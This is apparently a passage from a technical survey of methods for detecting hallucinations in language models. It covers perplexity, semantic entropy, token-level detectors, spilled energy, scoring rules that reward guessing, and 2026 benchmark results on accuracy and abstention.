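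Suppose a model writes a ten-token sentence about an invented footballer. Most of the tokens, such as those in "was a Polish footballer born in", would be easy to predict for any footballer. If nine tokens each have a probability of 90% and the year of birth has 5%, the perplexity is 1.48. If the model could have worded a correct answer in several ways, and each token therefore has a probability of 60%, the perplexity is 1.67. The invented biography is ranked as more reliable because it has the lower perplexity, since the guessed year is only one of the ten tokens averaged.

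A model can give even that token a high probability without having learned anything about the person, because Warsaw is a plausible birthplace for almost anyone with a Polish name. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) argues more generally that training rewards fluent continuations, which can give false statements a high likelihood. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.55 with Mistral-7B.

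### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, test whether a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. They want to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly named G12D.

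The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, with enough randomness for them to differ. The main tests used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c, scale the totals so that they sum to one, and compute SE = −Σ_c P(c) · log P(c).

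If the token probabilities are unavailable, P(c) can simply be the share of answers in the group, which works about as well. Here are four possible sets of five answers to a question about where a cyclist was born:

| Answers | Entropy of the wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Kraków", "In Kraków", "She was born in Kraków", "Łódź", "Gdańsk" | 1.61 | 0.95 |
| Five different wordings of "Kraków" | 1.61 | 0 |
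| Five different cities | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| "Kraków" five times, though she was born in Łódź | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the groups have shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, which gives an entropy of 0.95. Ordinary entropy is the same for the first three rows because it counts every wording as a separate answer.

The last row shows why semantic entropy misses consistent errors. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has a semantic entropy of zero, just like one that always gives the right answer. A model can make such a consistent error when its training text repeats a misconception. An ensemble has the same weakness when all its members choose "cat" for an airplane (Section 3). In a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar called confident and systematic failures the most dangerous.

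Across five sets of questions and six models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of the wordings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Farquhar and colleagues counted every wrong answer, including consistent errors, so arbitrary errors must have been common in these models.

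High semantic entropy doesn't always indicate ignorance either. A well-informed model asked to name any Polish city may give five different correct answers. The grouping can also go wrong. In one test it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", which made a correct answer look uncertain. OATML's own paper on the method, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), describes the opposite mistake, treating "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about encephalitis. It estimates that the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

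On the HotpotQA test above, semantic entropy scored 0.70, while Van Dijk's own detector, which needs only one answer, scored 0.78. The detector measures how strongly each attention head concentrates on a few tokens and feeds these measurements to a linear probe. However, the probe is trained on labelled answers to questions from the same dataset, whereas perplexity and semantic entropy need no labels.

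### Treating each token as a classification

A language model chooses its next token much as an image classifier chooses a label, and its classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) therefore applied two detectors designed for image classifiers to each token of an answer and averaged the scores.

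The first, NCI, measures how well the features z line up with the output weights w of the top token:

NCI = w · (z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖

Here μ should be the average of the training features. Usually only the developer can compute this average, so Liu and colleagues replace it with the point at which all tokens have logits as equal as possible. For Llama-3.2-3B, the model in their main test, this point is zero, so NCI is the maximum logit from Section 7 divided by the length of the feature vector.

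The second detector, fDBD, estimates how far the features would have to move before another token overtook the top one. For each alternative, it divides the gap between the two logits by the distance between the two tokens' weight vectors. If the top token leads by 3 and the weight vectors are 1.5 apart, the features would have to move by 2 units. The score is the average of this distance over the most likely alternatives, divided by ‖z − μ‖. On commonsense questions, using the 1,000 most likely alternatives gave an AUROC of 0.692, slightly better than the 0.682 from using the entire vocabulary.

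These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B, which wrote out its reasoning before each answer:

| Score | Commonsense questions | School maths problems | Multiple-choice algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.660 | 0.739 | 0.660 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 |
| fDBD | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 |

On the commonsense questions, NCI barely beat the maximum softmax probability, the simplest detector in Section 3. But with Qwen2.5-7B, the maximum softmax probability was no better than guessing on any of the three tasks, while NCI and fDBD scored between 0.716 and 0.782. Semantic entropy was at a disadvantage because Liu and colleagues sampled only three answers per question and two correct chains of reasoning can differ in many ways. They also report that their detectors' advantage can shrink on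 trivia questions, where answers are only a few tokens long.

Both detectors come from out-of-distribution research, but they measure how clearly one token outscores the others, so these results don't show that they recognise unfamiliar questions. A commonsense question about everyday objects may be typical of the training text and still give several tokens similar scores. The experiment therefore concerns wrong answers, the last of the four questions in Section 1.

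### Spilled energy

Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, compare the logits at two successive steps. Let f_i(x_i) be the logit of the token x_i that the model chose at step i, and let

L_i = log Σ_k exp(f_i(k))

be the log of the softmax's denominator at that step. With the vocabulary as the classes, −L_i is exactly the energy score of Section 5. Minut and colleagues read f_i(x_i) as an unnormalised log probability of the text up to and including x_i. At the next step, L_{i+1} adds up all possible continuations of that same text, so under this reading the two should be equal. The difference is the spilled energy:

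ΔE = f_i(x_i) − L_{i+1}

(The paper's definition equates two expressions with opposite signs, and this is the one written in logits.) Since log p(x_i) = f_i(x_i) − L_i, it can also be written as

ΔE = log p(x_i) + L_i − L_{i+1}

The spilled energy is therefore the log probability of the chosen token plus the change in the energy score from one step to the next. If "Rome" has a logit of 19.9 and L_i is 20, its probability is about 90%. If L_{i+1} is 22, the spilled energy is −2.1.

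Minut and colleagues treat a large discrepancy as a sign of error, but this doesn't follow from the mathematics. Adding the same number to every logit at one step changes ΔE without changing any probability, as with the energy score in Section 5. A model with perfect probabilities could therefore have any amount of spilled energy. Minut and colleagues acknowledge that training does not enforce the equality.

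The evidence for spilled energy is therefore experimental. Across nine benchmarks, its AUROC averaged 0.732 on the chat version of Llama 3 8B and 0.775 on the chat version of Mistral-7B, compared with 0.546 and 0.634 for the logit of the answer token alone. On the Llama model, its AUROC ranged from 0.477 for film reviews to 0.930 for a version of HotpotQA. Linear probes on the same model averaged 0.864 when trained and tested on the same benchmark, but 0.614 when tested on a different one. Spilled energy needs no training, so it is most attractive when the kind of question is unknown in advance.

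The energy score alone behaved erratically. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its AUROC was 0.899 for the chat version of Llama 3 and 0.109 for the base version, so the same rule ranked most pairs of answers correctly for the chat version and in reverse for the base version. This might be expected if training leaves the overall level of the logits largely unconstrained. It is also a reason for caution about the method in *Semantic Energy* (2025), where Ma, Pan and colleagues group answers by meaning but score the groups with logits instead of probabilities. They report that this helps in cases where semantic entropy fails.

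Spilled energy also requires knowing which tokens contain the answer. It often raises false alarms on punctuation and the first words of sentences, where many continuations are plausible. Minut and colleagues used another language model to extract the answer from longer texts. They reported a gain of about 24% from scoring only the answer's tokens.

### Why guessing pays

If a model's output and activations both contain some evidence that an answer is wrong, the model could in principle use that evidence to decline to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that neither pretraining nor post-training does much to encourage this.

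The first stage, pretraining, teaches a model to imitate a large body of text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that a model that does this well should produce some falsehoods even if the text contains none. The clearest case is facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about 20% of further birthday facts from the same source would concern people who don't appear in the training data. The model has no way to work out those people's birthdays.

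The 2025 paper turns this into a bound that also covers questions and answers of "I don't know". With N training examples, the error rate is, with 99% probability, at least

sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of facts that appear once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training frequencies. For birthdays E is 364. If sr is 20% and N is 100 million, the bound is about 18% minus δ. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would fit the text better.

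This doesn't make falsehoods inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never state one, but it would imitate ordinary text very badly. The second stage, post-training, could move a model toward replying "I don't know" when it lacks an answer.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage models from declining to answer. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right is then worth 0.05 points on average, while declining is worth zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining.

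Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. This is Chow's rule from Section 2, with t as the lowest acceptable confidence. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for 90%. (For 75% the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

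Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and declines the rest, while another also answers 60 correctly but guesses on the other 40 and gets 10 of them right. Under ordinary grading, the second model scores higher, 70 to 60. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, the second model's score falls to 40 while the first model's stays at 60.

The incentive to guess is real, but the paper doesn't measure how much of the guessing results from it. The paper contains a proof about pretraining and a count of benchmarks, but no experiment that trains a model under the other scoring rule. Differences in post-training seem to matter, since the larger Gemma 4 model often refused questions about athletes that Bielik answered.

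### Correct answers that lose to a rival

Models also give some wrong answers even though their intermediate layers contain evidence for the right one. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) gave 500 factual questions to each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When a model did not rank the first token of the correct answer highest, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to its middle layers. They counted the answer as decodable if its first token scored higher there than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question.

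By this test, the correct answer was decodable in 23% to 42% of failures. The test is fairly easy to pass, because a random choice between the correct answer and eight rival answers would pass 11% of the time. A separate probe trained to recognise correct answers passed on 27% to 31% of failures, compared with 10% to 15% for a probe trained on random labels, so the signal is real but absent from most failures.

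Ruscio and Thompson then strengthened the correct token at the last layer, to the level typical of the model's successes. This ranked it first in 83% to 92% of failures, but when the model continued writing, only 31% to 38% of the complete answers were right. Failures with a decodable answer were no easier to repair than the others. The edit requires knowing the correct answer, so it isn't a practical remedy.

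For some facts, a model also answered correctly when the question was phrased one way and failed when it was phrased another. Copying activations from the successful version into the failing one, at the input to the last quarter of the network, made the correct token the top prediction in 56% to 89% of cases. Activations from a different question did this in at most 12%. So neither a wrong answer nor a recognised name is enough to tell whether the model contains the relevant facts.

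### Accuracy and abstention in 2026

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in many fields, uses scoring close to what Kalai and colleagues recommend. Its index rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. This amounts to a confidence target of 50%. When the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero.

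Scores have risen a great deal since then. On a 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but an index of only 46. If the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, these figures also show roughly how often each model answers wrongly:

| Model | Index | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly right |
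|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | at most 66% | at most 12% | at least 22% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | at most 66% | at most 18% | at least 16% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44 | at most 65% | at most 21% | at least 14% |

The limits follow from the absence of Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra from the published list of the three highest accuracies. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from an earlier list by Artificial Analysis, on which Fable 5.1 had an index of 43. Gemini 4 Carbon leads because it gives fewer wrong answers, although Fable 5.1 gives more right ones. Of the questions it didn't get right, Fable 5.1 answered about two-thirds wrongly, compared with at most about a third for Gemini 4 Carbon.

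Artificial Analysis calls this last figure the hallucination rate. It is easy to misread on its own, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The lowest rate on the earlier list, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Accuracy alone can favor models that guess, because guessing never lowers it. The highest accuracy has also risen, from 57% for GPT-5.5 on a list published earlier in 2026.

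A user who penalizes wrong answers more heavily would rank these models differently from one who only wants more right answers than wrong ones. With a confidence target of 90%, each wrong answer loses 9 points. Fable 5.1's answers would score −130, far worse than declining everything, and Gemini 4 Carbon's would score above zero only if fewer than about 7% of them were wrong. Both models might decline more often if the instructions stated the penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the target written into each question.
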